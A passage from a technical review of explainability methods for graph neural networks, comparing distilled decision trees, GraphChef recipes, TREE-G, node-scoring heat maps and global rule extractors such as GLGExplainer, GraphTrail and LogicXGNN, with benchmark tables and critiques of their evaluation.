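On PROTEINS the GCN is wrong on 28% of graphs, the distilled tree on 27%, and they disagree on 16%. Both are wrong on (28 + 27 − 16) / 2 = 19.5%, so the tree repeats about 70% of the GCN's mistakes. The same calculation for the other models and datasets yields these approximate values:

| Dataset | Repeated by IDT(GCN) | Repeated by IDT(True) | Repeated by GIN |
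|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 6% | 0% | 50% |
| BZR | 53% | 45% | 76% |
| PROTEINS | 70% | 66% | 80% |
| Degree rule | 46% | 4% | 75% |
| Three-level rule | 21% | 3% | 61% |

(The published figures are rounded to whole percentages, which could shift the values for AIDS by around ten points and the others by less.)

The degree rule gives the clearest evidence that distillation works. The distilled tree repeats nearly half of the GCN's mistakes, which it must have learned from the network, because a tree trained on the true labels repeats almost none of them. The three-level rule shows the same pattern, although the two trees look nearly equivalent on fidelity alone (83% and 81%).

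On the AIDS dataset, the distilled tree repeats hardly any of the GCN's mistakes. It relies on the number of atoms and classifies 99% of the compounds correctly, which makes it more accurate than the GCN. It is therefore almost no help in identifying the compounds that the GCN misclassifies.

Two things might explain why a tree trained on a network's answers avoids the network's errors. The errors may follow no simple pattern, so pruning removes the branches that would have reproduced them. Or the network may make fewer mistakes on the training graphs than on the test graphs, leaving the tree few mistakes to learn. Comparing fidelity on the two sets of graphs would help tell these explanations apart.

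### Datasets with many features

GraphChef's accuracy falls sharply on some datasets with many input features. Müller and colleagues tested four citation networks, where each node is a paper and the task is to predict its subfield. The last column applies the limits on fidelity from above to the dish network and the unpruned recipe. (For OGBN-Arxiv the two accuracies add up to less than 100%, so the lower limit is zero.)

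| Dataset | Features | GIN | Dish network | Recipe, unpruned | Recipe, pruned | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1,433 | 87% | 82% | 69% | 68% | 51–87% |
| CiteSeer | 3,703 | 77% | 70% | 61% | 61% | 31–91% |
| PubMed | 500 | 88% | 87% | 85% | 85% | 72–98% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 128 | 68% | 68% | 28% | – | 0–60% |

For OGBN-Arxiv, accuracy alone shows that the recipe gives a different answer from the dish network for at least 40% of the papers. The recipe's accuracy there also varies a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

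Accuracy can fall at two stages. The first is the encoder, which reduces a paper's features to one of ten states before message passing begins. This lowers accuracy by five points on Cora, seven on CiteSeer and one on PubMed. Müller and colleagues said in *DT+GNN* that discrete states don't hurt performance in practice. That was true of the 13 datasets in that study, but not of Cora and CiteSeer.

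The second stage, converting the perceptrons into trees, causes a larger drop on all four datasets: 13 points on Cora, 9 on CiteSeer, 2 on PubMed and 40 on OGBN-Arxiv. Müller and colleagues point to the size limit. A tree with at most 99 tests can use at most 99 features, and only the encoder's tree uses the original features, since all later trees work with states. The entire recipe therefore depends on at most 99 of the 1,433 word features for Cora and at most 99 of 3,703 for CiteSeer.

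Trees also combine weak evidence badly. A perceptron can add up small contributions from hundreds of words, but a tree tests one word at a time. Suppose a paper should go into a certain state if it contains at least 3 of 10 typical words. One unit of a perceptron can compute this by adding up the words and comparing the total with a threshold. A tree has to keep track of the count along every path, and the smallest tree that does so has

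$$\binom{11}{3} = 165$$

leaves, which is already over the limit. TREPAN's tests, which can require at least m of n conditions, would handle this rule in one step, but GraphChef's encoder has no such tests.

The number of features can't be the main problem on OGBN-Arxiv, which has fewer than PubMed. What sets it apart is that it has 40 classes and that Müller and colleagues gave its nodes 50 states. With 100 leaves, a tree that assigns all 50 states has only two leaves for each on average, and the decoder's tree has two and a half for each class. Mistakes in the early trees then spread through the later ones. Müller and colleagues don't report results for larger trees, which would show how much of the loss is due to the size limit. (They also describe the dish network as losing accuracy on OGBN-Arxiv about as much as on CiteSeer, but their table has the same accuracy for it as for GIN.)

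The recipe scores 28% before any pruning, so pruning is not the cause of the low accuracy. Without pruning, the trees stay too large to read, but pruning was too slow to be feasible here because seven trees with 100 leaves each could require about 490,000 runs over the dataset.

Müller and colleagues suggest reducing the number of inputs before applying GraphChef, but they haven't tested this. They propose principal component analysis, which would replace the features with a few weighted sums, so a tree could use many words in a single test. However, the test might be "component 3 is above 0.2", where component 3 mixes all 1,433 words, and the reader would again have to interpret a list of decimals. They also propose clustering, which could allow tests that are easier to understand, such as "contains several words about genetics", if it grouped related words sensibly. Finally, they mention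 training methods such as those of Wu and of Schaaf, which steer a network towards weights that small trees can imitate. These would leave the features unchanged but might make the network less accurate.

### TREE-G, a tree method without a network

Trees can also learn about graphs without any network to imitate. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *TREE-G*, changed the tests of an ordinary decision tree so that they can use edges, and trained the trees directly on the true labels. For a node $v$, each test has the form

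$$\Big(\big(A^d \circ M(S)\big)\, f\Big)_v > \theta.$$

Here $f$ lists the value of one feature for each node, and $A^d$ contains the number of walks of length $d$ between each pair of nodes. The mask $M(S)$ sets some of these numbers to zero, for example those for walks that start outside a set of nodes $S$. With $d = 0$ the test uses the node's own feature, and with $d = 1$ it sums the feature over the node's neighbours in $S$. To classify whole graphs, the test combines the results for all nodes by taking the sum, mean, minimum or maximum.

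In TREE-G, the set $S$ comes from an earlier test in the same tree. Take the four-node graph with edges a–b, a–c, b–c and b–d, where a and d have attribute q. The test "more than 0 neighbours with q" is true for b and c and false for a and d. A later test on the false branch can then count each node's neighbours in the set {b, c}, which gives 2 for a and 1 for d. An IDT would need a second tree to do this.

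Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also prove that TREE-G can distinguish some graphs that no message-passing network can. For example, it can tell two triangles from a six-node ring, because a node in a triangle has two three-step walks back to itself, one in each direction, while a node in the ring has none. But the researchers found that walks of at most two steps were enough for high accuracy, so this ability probably contributed little to their results.

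Their experiments include versions of TREE-G without some of its parts. These are the accuracies in percent on seven datasets that Müller and colleagues also used:

| Dataset | GIN | TREE-G without edges or sets | TREE-G with edges only | Full TREE-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 72.2 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 75.6 |
| MUTAG | 84.5 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 91.1 |
| Mutagenicity | 69.4 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 83.0 |
| Cora | 80.0 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 83.5 |
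| CiteSeer | 75.1 | 70.2 | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| PubMed | 75.3 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 73.8 | 67.1 | 67.5 | 74.7 |

TREE-G beat every GNN tested on 7 of 10 graph classification tasks. The TREE-G paper also reports wins on 4 of 7 node-level tasks, although one of these is a tie with GIN at the published precision.

The PROTEINS row independently supports the finding from GraphChef's baselines that models that ignore edges can match a GNN on this dataset. On Mutagenicity, edges alone add almost nothing to TREE-G, but the sets add nearly six points, and they add about seven on OGBN-Arxiv. The sets let TREE-G refer back to the results of earlier tests, as IDTs and GraphChef do from one layer to the next, so these gains are some evidence that such nesting matters on real data.

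Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the splits and training differ. GIN scores 69.4% on Mutagenicity here but 81% in Müller and colleagues' experiments, a larger difference than the gap between their GIN and their recipe. Whether trees appear to match or beat GNNs therefore depends partly on how well the GNN was trained. Surprisingly, on Cora, a version of TREE-G that ignores all citations comes within a point of a GCN, which scores 81.0%.

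With that caution, TREE-G's 83.0% on Mutagenicity suggests that threshold tests can capture most of what a GNN uses on that dataset, and that the recipe's 75% isn't a limit on trees in general. But the TREE-G scores come from gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The sum of so many trees is too complex for a reader to follow, even though each tree is readable on its own.

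## Turning a recipe into node scores, and comparison with explainers that highlight nodes

Most explainers for graph neural networks are instance-level, meaning they explain one prediction by scoring each node or edge. People usually view these scores as a heat map. A GraphChef recipe covers a whole dataset, so benchmarks for heat maps don't apply to it directly. Müller and colleagues therefore also derive node scores from their recipes. The scores contain less information than the trees, but they allow a comparison with other methods.

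### How the usual explainers score a graph

The simplest explainers use gradients, which measure how much the score for a class would change if a node's features changed slightly. Longa and colleagues describe using the largest gradient among a node's features as the node's score. A gradient only describes small changes, so it can be zero where a larger change would matter. Integrated gradients address this by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral input, often all zeros, to the actual input.

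GNNExplainer (Ying et al., 2019) looks for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction. It gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, because even a graph with 30 edges has over a billion possible sets of edges, too many to try one by one. An extra term in the objective pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, so that each edge is clearly included or excluded.

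PGMExplainer, which Vu and Thai published in 2020, treats the graph neural network as a black box. It repeatedly changes the features of randomly chosen nodes and records how the prediction changes. It then fits a Bayesian network to these records to model which variables depend on which.

Some explainers, such as GNNExplainer, score edges, while others, such as PGMExplainer, score nodes. To compare them, Longa and colleagues convert edge scores to node scores by giving each node the average weight of its edges.

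### Scoring the features of a tree

To score nodes, GraphChef first uses the TreeSHAP algorithm to calculate, for each node, how much each feature contributed to a decision tree's output. TreeSHAP measures this contribution with Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

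Take a tree that puts a node in state 1 if the node passes three tests, and suppose that half the training rows that reach each test pass it:

1. The node is in state A.
2. It has more than one neighbour in state A.
3. It has more neighbours in state A than in state B.

Before any feature is known, the chance of state 1 is 1/8. For a node that passes all three tests, it rises to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1 as the features become known. Each feature is equally often first, second and third, so each gets

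$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{7}{24} \approx 0.292.$$

Features that the tree doesn't use get zero.

### Passing the scores back to nodes

A feature such as "more than one neighbour in state A" isn't a node, so GraphChef has to divide its value among nodes, layer by layer. Let $e_{v,i}$ be a list of scores for how much each node in the graph contributed to $v$ being in state $i$. After the encoder, each node is its own explanation, so the list has a 1 for $v$ and 0 for all others.

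In the formulas below, $t$ is the new state, $N_i(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$ in state $i$, and $\phi$ is the TreeSHAP value of a feature for node $v$ and state $t$. The three kinds of feature contribute

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{state:}\quad & \sigma_{v,t} = \sum_i \phi^{S}_{i,t}\; \mathrm{sign}_i(v)\; e_{v,i} \\
\text{count:}\quad & \mu_{v,t} = \sum_i \phi^{C}_{i,t}\; \frac{1}{|N_i(v)|} \sum_{w \in N_i(v)} e_{w,i} \\
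\text{comparison:}\quad & \delta_{v,t} = \sum_{i \ne j} \phi^{\Delta}_{ij,t}\; \frac{\sum_{w \in N_i(v)} e_{w,i} - \sum_{w \in N_j(v)} e_{w,j}}{|N_i(v)| + |N_j(v)|}\; \mathbb{1}_{ij}(v)
\end{aligned}
$$

A state feature's value is assigned to the node itself, with sign +1 if the node is in state $i$ and −1 if it isn't. A count feature's value is split equally among the neighbours in that state. For a comparison feature, neighbours in the larger group get positive scores and those in the smaller group get negative ones. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{ij}$ is 1 if the comparison is true.

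Now let $v$ be in state A, with neighbours x and y in state A and z in state B. It passes all three tests in the tree above. If this is the first layer after the encoder, the scores are:

| Node | State feature | Count feature | Comparison feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.292 | 0 | 0 | 0.292 |
| x | 0 | 0.146 | 0.097 | 0.243 |
| y | 0 | 0.146 | 0.097 | 0.243 |
| z | 0 | 0 | −0.097 | −0.097 |

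The next layer uses these totals in place of the starting lists, so importance spreads to more distant nodes with each layer. The decoder works in the same way. When it classifies a whole graph, it divides the value of a count among all nodes that were in the relevant state.

In *DT+GNN* (2022), Müller and colleagues use the sum of the three contributions. In their 2024 paper, they also add the scores from the previous layer, then scale the result so that the scores sum to 1. Adding the previous layer's scores makes a large difference in the example. Scaling only the totals in the table gives $v$ 0.43 and x and y 0.36 each, compared with 0.77 and 0.14 when the previous layer's scores are added first.

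### When a comparison is false

The papers also define the indicator for comparison features differently. When the comparison is false, the indicator is −1 in the 2022 paper and 0 in the appendix of the 2024 paper.

Suppose a tree has a single test, "more neighbours in A than in B", and puts nodes that fail it in state 2. Half of all nodes fail. A node with one neighbour in A and two in B fails, so it is in state 2 only because of its neighbours, and the test has a TreeSHAP value of 0.5 for that state.

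| Neighbour | Indicator −1 (2022) | Indicator 0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| The one in A | −0.167 | 0 |
| Each of the two in B | 0.167 | 0 |

The 2022 definition credits the neighbours in B, while the 2024 definition credits no neighbours and leaves the node with only its earlier scores. Under the 2024 definition, the heat map also depends on the direction in which the tree states the comparison, which is arbitrary. If the tree had tested "more in B than in A", the comparison would be true for this node, and both definitions would give the scores in the 2022 column.

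Such cases are common. In the MUTAG recipe, for example, most atoms get their second-layer state by failing a comparison. The main text of the 2024 paper describes the majority as getting positive importance, with no exception for false comparisons. This fits the 2022 formula better, so the 0 in the appendix may be a mistake. Müller and colleagues don't report scores for both versions, so the effect on their results is unknown.

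Count features have a related problem because their formula has no sign. In the PROTEINS example from the first section, a protein with 9 non-sheets and 2 sheets is an enzyme because it has at most 3 sheets. The number of sheets therefore gets a positive TreeSHAP value for the enzyme class, which the formula divides between the two sheets. The heat map highlights both sheets, although two more sheets would put the protein in the other class. GraphChef's own node scores can therefore mislead in the way its recipes are meant to avoid.

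A node can be in a state because it has no neighbours of a certain kind. The count formula then divides by zero, and however the code handles this case, no neighbour can receive the credit.

### Scores on the benchmarks

Müller and colleagues evaluate the node scores on five synthetic datasets with a known ground truth, the set of nodes that should explain the prediction. If the ground truth has $n$ nodes, they compute the share of the $n$ highest-scoring nodes that belong to it, so an explainer can't improve its result by highlighting everything.

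| Explainer | Infection | Saturation | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.882 | 0.905 | 0.667 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.875 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.965 | 0.968 | 0.892 |
| GraphChef | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.927 |

"Saturation" is another name for the Negative Evidence dataset, as the published code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* shows.

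GraphChef has the best score on Tree-Grid, ties with the gradient method on Saturation and comes last on Tree-Cycles. Müller and colleagues fairly call it competitive. Its clearest advantage is over GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer on the first two datasets, but the gradient method does at least as well there and is much simpler.

GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer probably score low on Saturation because of how they work. If a node has six red neighbours and four blue ones, keeping just one red neighbour is enough to preserve the prediction "more red", so GNNExplainer can leave out the others. Changing one neighbour at random doesn't make blue the majority, so PGMExplainer may find no single node that matters.

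Only GraphChef's row comes from new experiments. Müller and colleagues copied the other rows from three earlier papers, which explained different networks. For example, the code for the Infection baselines trains a network with four GraphConv layers by default, while GraphChef's recipe for that dataset has five dish layers. The table therefore compares pairs of networks and explainers, and one can't tell whether the network or the explainer causes a difference between rows.

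The rows may not use the same measure. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) points out that "accuracy" in the GNNExplainer paper is the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for edges. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the ground truth gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside it, and it can be high even when the top of the ranking is wrong. Suppose 6 of 56 edges belong to the ground truth and an explainer ranks them 7th to 12th. None of the top six is correct, so the share used for GraphChef would be 0. But each correct edge ranks above 44 of the 50 incorrect edges, so the AUC is 0.88.

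At least some of the copied scores for BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are therefore probably not comparable with GraphChef's, so a difference such as 0.94 against 0.925 on BA-Shapes is not evidence that either method is better.

### The dispute over ground truth

All these scores assume that the network uses the pattern that the designers of the dataset had in mind. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, challenged this assumption. If the network solves the task in another way, a correct explanation of the network gets a low score and a wrong one can get a high score. Himmelhuber and colleagues also argue that the house isn't the best ground truth for BA-Shapes. (Two of the three people who wrote the first paper also worked on GraphChef, but none of those who wrote the second did.)

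Several things can go wrong with node scores. A network may need only part of the motif to make its prediction. It may also choose a class by default, as GraphChef's recipe does with cycles in BA-2Motifs, so that no node in a cycle graph is a reason for the prediction. The 2024 method still scales the scores to sum to 1, so some nodes must look important. Müller and colleagues warn that the scores for cycles can't be trusted, and their comparison doesn't include BA-2Motifs.

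*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) identifies two more problems. A network may be a weak predictor that uses an entirely different rationale from the ground truth, and some ground truths are so easy to find that choosing nodes or edges at random can recover them. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, also questions whether a model used the planted pattern at all.

Müller and colleagues use this criticism to defend their scores on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, where their recipes rely on shortcuts instead of the whole motif.

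GraphChef's scores are consistent with this defence. In Tree-Cycles, the recipe recognises a ring node without using the opposite node of the ring. Finding five of the six nodes would give a score of 0.83, and GraphChef scores 0.84. In Tree-Grid, the recipe recognises a corner node without using the opposite corner. If the explanations missed one of the nine grid nodes only for the four corners, the average score would be 0.95. If they missed one for every node, it would be 0.89. GraphChef scores 0.927, which is between the two.

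But a method that picked one wrong node per motif for any other reason would get the same scores. The match is also less exact than it seems, because Müller and colleagues describe the correct explanation for one ring node as the neighbours of its neighbours, which would exclude its direct neighbours as well. The measure always takes six nodes, so it fills the rest with whichever nodes come next.

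The defence is stronger for GraphChef than it would be for most methods, because anyone can read the recipe and check that the opposite node plays no role. With an ordinary GNN, "the network must have used a shortcut" is only a guess. However, the defence has three limits:

- It applies to the other explainers too. If their networks also used shortcuts, then PGMExplainer's 0.968 on Tree-Cycles may be too high, and its 0.892 on Tree-Grid may be right for its network.
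- It removes the evidence in GraphChef's favour along with the evidence against it. If the whole grid is the wrong ground truth, the best score on Tree-Grid is no achievement.
- It doesn't cover the 0.95 on Infection, a dataset that Faber and colleagues designed to have a reliable ground truth. Müller and colleagues don't explain this shortfall.

### How to test the defence

Removing the opposite node from a ring could test the claim about Tree-Cycles. Under the printed recipe, the ring node being classified stays in the cycle class, because its two neighbours have at least as many neighbours as before and it still has no neighbouring leaf. The same edit on a separately trained GIN would show whether that network's prediction depends on the complete ring. If the prediction changed, a heat map that left out the opposite node would omit a node that affects the prediction.

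A recipe can supply the ground truth for checking node scores. A program could change each node or edge in turn, rerun the recipe and record which changes alter the prediction. Comparing this record with GraphChef's node scores would test the scoring method without relying on the dataset's planted motifs. Changing one node at a time would miss the effect of interchangeable nodes, such as many red neighbours, so the program would also have to change nodes in groups.

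A third test would train a network on a version of Tree-Cycles in which short chains attached to the tree make the shortcut fail. The network would then have to use more of the motif, so GraphChef's score should rise if the defence is right.

Finally, one could run every explainer on the same dish network. Gradients and GNNExplainer can use its perceptrons, and PGMExplainer needs only predictions, so it could also explain the finished recipe. This would remove the difference between networks that makes the published table hard to interpret.

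### Scores without a ground truth

Because of these problems, many studies grade explanations by how the network's prediction changes when one removes part of the graph. They call this "fidelity", the same word used for the share of predictions on which a tree and a network agree. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) distinguishes two versions. Necessity is how much the output drops when one removes the explanation from the graph, and sufficiency is how well the network maintains its output when one keeps only the explanation. That paper uses "fidelity+" for necessity, but *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) uses it for sufficiency.

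Some evidence suggests that explainers that do well on these scores also do well when judged against planted motifs. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports high positive correlations between the two measures on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of compounds. Planted motifs may therefore still be useful for ranking explainers. But the correlations don't show that the whole motif is the correct explanation, because an explainer that finds only the part of the motif a network uses will also tend to do well on both measures.

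The result also depends on how one removes part of a graph. Deleting edges can produce graphs unlike any in the training data, and a network may then change its output just because the graph is unusual. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* describes several attempts to address this. GInX-Eval retrains the network on the altered graphs, while Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity use randomisation or fine-tuning.

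Recipes show another reason why removal is difficult. In the REDDIT-BINARY recipe, a user is central only with more than 45 neighbours. If an explanation keeps a central user and only the ten most important neighbours, the user is no longer central, so the explanation would get a poor sufficiency score even if it had picked the right users. To preserve the prediction, it would have to keep at least 46 neighbours, which would crowd the heat map.

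Good scores on these measures don't guarantee a good explanation either. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026) studies networks that select a subgraph as their explanation and classify the graph from it. Many such networks can classify as well as possible while selecting a subgraph unrelated to how they reach the class, and most of the usual measures can fail to detect this. GraphChef's trees avoid this problem because they make the predictions themselves. Its heat maps are calculated separately, so they need testing like any others.

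### Which explainers do best

*GraphFramEx*, a 2022 evaluation framework, found that no instance-level explainer was best on all dimensions. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* tested eight methods and found that they fail when the ground truth is a large subgraph. This is a concern for rules about a whole graph, such as "at least 15 users in state 0", because the full explanation includes many nodes.

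In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the simple method of multiplying each input by its gradient matched or beat more complex explainers, including some made for graphs. This agrees with the gradient method's perfect scores on Infection and Saturation. However, the benchmark included only explainers that can handle both node and edge tasks and score features and edges at the same time. This excluded several methods made for graphs and would also exclude GraphChef, which scores only nodes.

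Most evaluations compare several explainers on the same few networks, as *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* points out, so their rankings may not hold for other networks. Longa and colleagues tested more widely than most, with twelve explainers, eight kinds of network and six datasets. They also used a more careful ground truth for Infection. If a node is close to an infected one, a path between them is enough to explain its class. If it isn't, the explanation includes every short path that leads to the node, because the network has to check all of them to rule out an infection.

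## Comparison with other methods that extract rules for a whole dataset

GraphChef's closest competitors also produce one set of rules for a whole dataset, whereas explainers that highlight nodes explain one prediction at a time. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues presented GLGExplainer in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) and describe it as the first method to explain a GNN's overall behaviour with logic formulas. In *GraphTrail* (2024), Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues tried to do the same without relying on an explainer for single graphs. The first version of *LogicXGNN*, from 2025, was titled *Extracting Interpretable Logic Rules from Graph Neural Networks*, and the latest version appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

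All these methods explain an ordinary trained network in similar stages. They collect small patterns, called concepts, and look for a logic formula that predicts the network's class from the concepts in a graph. They then show each concept as a piece of a graph.

### Finding the concepts

GLGExplainer starts with PGExplainer, an instance-level explainer that gives every edge a weight. It drops the edges with low weights, and each connected piece that remains is a candidate pattern. A small GIN turns each piece into a vector, and the method learns a few "prototype" vectors to which it assigns the pieces. If $D_i$ is the squared distance from a piece to prototype $i$, that prototype's share of the piece is

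$$\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}, \qquad r_i = \frac{D_i + 1}{D_i + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With squared distances of 0.1 and 2 and a negligible $\epsilon$, the values of $r$ are 11 and 1.5, so the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. The method then assigns the piece entirely to the prototype with the largest share. It does this with the same straight-through trick that can give each node in a dish network a single state. Azzolin and colleagues found that this step more than doubled the fidelity of the extracted formulas.

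GraphTrail uses computation trees as its concepts. A node's computation tree has the node at the root, its neighbours one level below, their neighbours below those, and so on for $L$ levels, where $L$ is the number of message-passing rounds. After these rounds, the node's vector depends only on this tree, so nodes with identical trees get identical vectors. A graph with $n$ nodes has only $n$ such trees but up to $2^n$ subgraphs, so there are far fewer candidates to search.

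The method ranks the trees by their Shapley values, which TreeSHAP also uses. The payoff for a set $S$ of trees is how well the network predicts the true labels when it pools only the nodes whose trees are in $S$. For a network that sums its node vectors, the graph's vector is then

$$h_G^S = \sum_{i \in S} C_G[i]\, h_i,$$

where $C_G[i]$ is the number of nodes in the graph with tree $i$, and $h_i$ is the vector that the network gives them. Armgaan and colleagues keep the highest-ranked trees, and fidelity levels off at about 50 trees on most datasets. The ranking matters, because choosing the trees at random lowers fidelity on Mutagenicity from 72% to 55%.

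LogicXGNN uses decision trees at several points. The first tree predicts the class that the network assigns to a graph from the average of the graph's node vectors. Its splits show which entries of this average separate the classes, and at what thresholds. LogicXGNN then applies the same thresholds to each node's vector, which gives the node a short string of zeros and ones. A concept consists of this string and the shape of the node's surroundings within $L$ steps.

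Applying a threshold to single nodes instead of their average loses information. For example, if the threshold is 0.18 and a graph has two nodes with values of 0.5 and −0.3, one node is above the threshold but the average of 0.1 is below it. For a network that averages node values, the number of nodes above the threshold and their distance from it both matter. The share tests in IDTs capture some of this, while LogicXGNN records only whether a graph contains a node above the threshold.

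The concepts are also very specific, because one extra edge near a node can change the shape of its neighbourhood. In the printed rules for BAMultiShapes, the concept numbers go up to 4,495, while the training graphs have about 32,000 nodes. If the numbering is consecutive, a concept covers an average of about seven nodes or fewer. By contrast, a GraphChef test such as "at least three neighbours" covers many shapes.

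### Combining them into a rule

GLGExplainer records only whether a graph contains each concept. It then trains a small neural network to predict the GNN's class, and a truth table can be read off that network. On Mutagenicity, it needs two concepts, and the rule is that a compound is mutagenic if the highlighted pieces include a nitro group. On BAMultiShapes, it combines six concepts in 14 clauses. Azzolin and colleagues report a fidelity of 96% on BAMultiShapes, 81% on Mutagenicity and 85% on a dataset of face-to-face contacts in a hospital, where the GNN predicts whether a person is a doctor or a nurse.

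GraphTrail searches for formulas with an evolutionary algorithm. It changes and recombines formulas made of "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or", and favours those with a low value of

$$\text{disagreements with the network} + \alpha \times \text{length of the formula}.$$

This is the same kind of compromise as pruning an IDT's last tree. Armgaan and colleagues report 87% fidelity on BAMultiShapes, 82% on MUTAG, and 72% on both Mutagenicity and NCI1, a set of compounds labelled by their activity against cancer. Chemists have identified eight structures that mark 75% of the mutagens in Mutagenicity. The formula for that dataset contains four of them, plus fragments that could be extended to two more.

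In LogicXGNN, a second decision tree, whose depth the user sets, predicts the network's class from the concepts in each graph. The printed tree for BBBP has seven tests, but two of them make no difference because both answers lead to the same class. The method builds the rules only from training graphs that the network classified correctly, so the tree gets no examples of the network's mistakes, which a user would need to find out where the network goes wrong.

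### Showing the concepts to a reader

Readers can't understand a formula over vectors or computation trees until they have a picture of what each symbol stands for, and that picture may misrepresent the symbol even if the formula is correct.

GLGExplainer represents each cluster by the piece closest to its prototype, which works only if the pieces in a cluster are alike. Armgaan and colleagues drew five members of one MUTAG cluster at random and found four different types of graph among them. When they replaced each cluster with its representative and checked which test graphs contained it, fidelity fell from 74% to 61% on MUTAG and from 48% to zero on BAMultiShapes.

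GraphTrail replaces each computation tree with the most common neighbourhood that produces it, but different neighbourhoods can produce the same tree. For example, without node features, a node in a triangle has the same computation tree as a node in a six-node ring. Showing one instead of the other would change what the reader learns but not the formula's fidelity. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge this dilemma between readability and faithfulness to how the network computes.

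GraphTrail's software also has a bug that can attach atom types to the wrong nodes. *LogicXGNN* reports that this produces impossible molecules, such as rings that contain hydrogen, and that the GraphTrail team confirmed they had redrawn subgraphs by hand for their paper.

*LogicXGNN* therefore proposes "data-grounded" fidelity, which tests the rules as the reader sees them. A prediction counts as correct only if the rule for exactly one class applies and that class is the network's. The measure gives rarer classes extra weight. If two classes have equal weight, a rule that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The following table compares this with the usual fidelity over concepts, in percent:

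| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, as shown | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, as shown | LogicXGNN, as shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 58 | 31 | 85 | 80 | 83 |
| BBBP | 53 | no rules | 97 | 50 | 85 |
| Mutagenicity | 62 | 39 | 74 | 66 | 81 |
| NCI1 | 58 | 10 | 69 | 60 | 74 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 54 | 0 | 67 | 35 | 74 |

On the BBBP dataset, GraphTrail's formula agrees with the network on 97% of compounds, but the subgraphs in the explanation match no real molecule, so the rule as shown gives every compound the same class.

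LogicXGNN avoids this problem with a third set of decision trees, which explain the concepts in terms of the original features. For one concept on BBBP, the tree's conditions can be met in two ways. The first requires one oxygen atom in a certain position and at least one carbon–oxygen bond in another. The second requires no oxygen in that first position, at least two such bonds and no carbon–nitrogen bond. Like GraphChef's trees, which count neighbours, these tests count atoms and bonds, but only within one node's surroundings.

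The comparison probably overstates LogicXGNN's advantage somewhat. Its concepts can match any graph that satisfies these feature tests, while the other methods must find an exact copy of a subgraph. The paper also reports the best result across several tree depths and doesn't say whether the depth was chosen using the test graphs.

The claim that LogicXGNN is 10 to 100 times faster holds against GraphTrail, but LogicXGNN is only about 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast as GLGExplainer on the three sets of compounds. It does scale better than both. On 203,088 Reddit threads, it took a little over an hour and reached a fidelity of 87%, while the other two hit a 12-hour limit. On a similar set of Twitch networks, its fidelity was 60% in the main results and averaged 57% in the log of individual runs, not far above 50% in either case.

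### Motifs or neighbour counts

BAMultiShapes is the standard test for these methods because its labels follow a known rule based on whether a graph contains exactly two of three shapes (house, grid and wheel). GLGExplainer's formula matches this rule except that it puts graphs with all three shapes in the two-shape class. Azzolin and colleagues found that the network itself misclassifies every training graph with all three shapes, which is good evidence that the formula describes the network's behavior and not just the labels.

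However, a formula made of shapes can describe a network only in terms of shapes. The IDT for this dataset uses only neighbour counts, so a network could also classify the graphs from those alone. If a network had learned only that two-shape graphs have many nodes with at least three neighbours, it would also misclassify graphs with all three shapes. GLGExplainer's formula would then correctly identify which graphs the network misclassifies but give a misleading explanation of why.

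The same objection applies to TreeX, a method from *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025). Its rules combine subgraphs, and it measures how much each rule adds to the score for a class. The paper argues that BAMultiShapes is a fair test of whether an explainer recovers the true rule, because the network being explained is 100% accurate. But a network that only counted neighbours could be just as accurate, so the network's rule may differ from the true rule for the labels.

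*LogicXGNN* also claims to recover the labelling rule, in full at a tree depth of ten. At a depth of five, it matches the pair of concepts 280 and 113 to "wheel and grid". But in the printed tree, the test for concept 113 doesn't affect the result, because graphs go into the two-shape class with or without that concept. The other pair in the example, concepts 52 and 55, does affect the class.

One could test what a network uses by adding single nodes to the random part of a graph. This changes the numbers of neighbours but leaves all the shapes in place, so a network that detects shapes should give the same answer.

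### Rules about size

Pluska and colleagues object that subgraphs cannot easily express "more than 12 nodes". They name three methods in this objection: GLGExplainer, GraphChef and XGNN, which generates a typical graph for each class.

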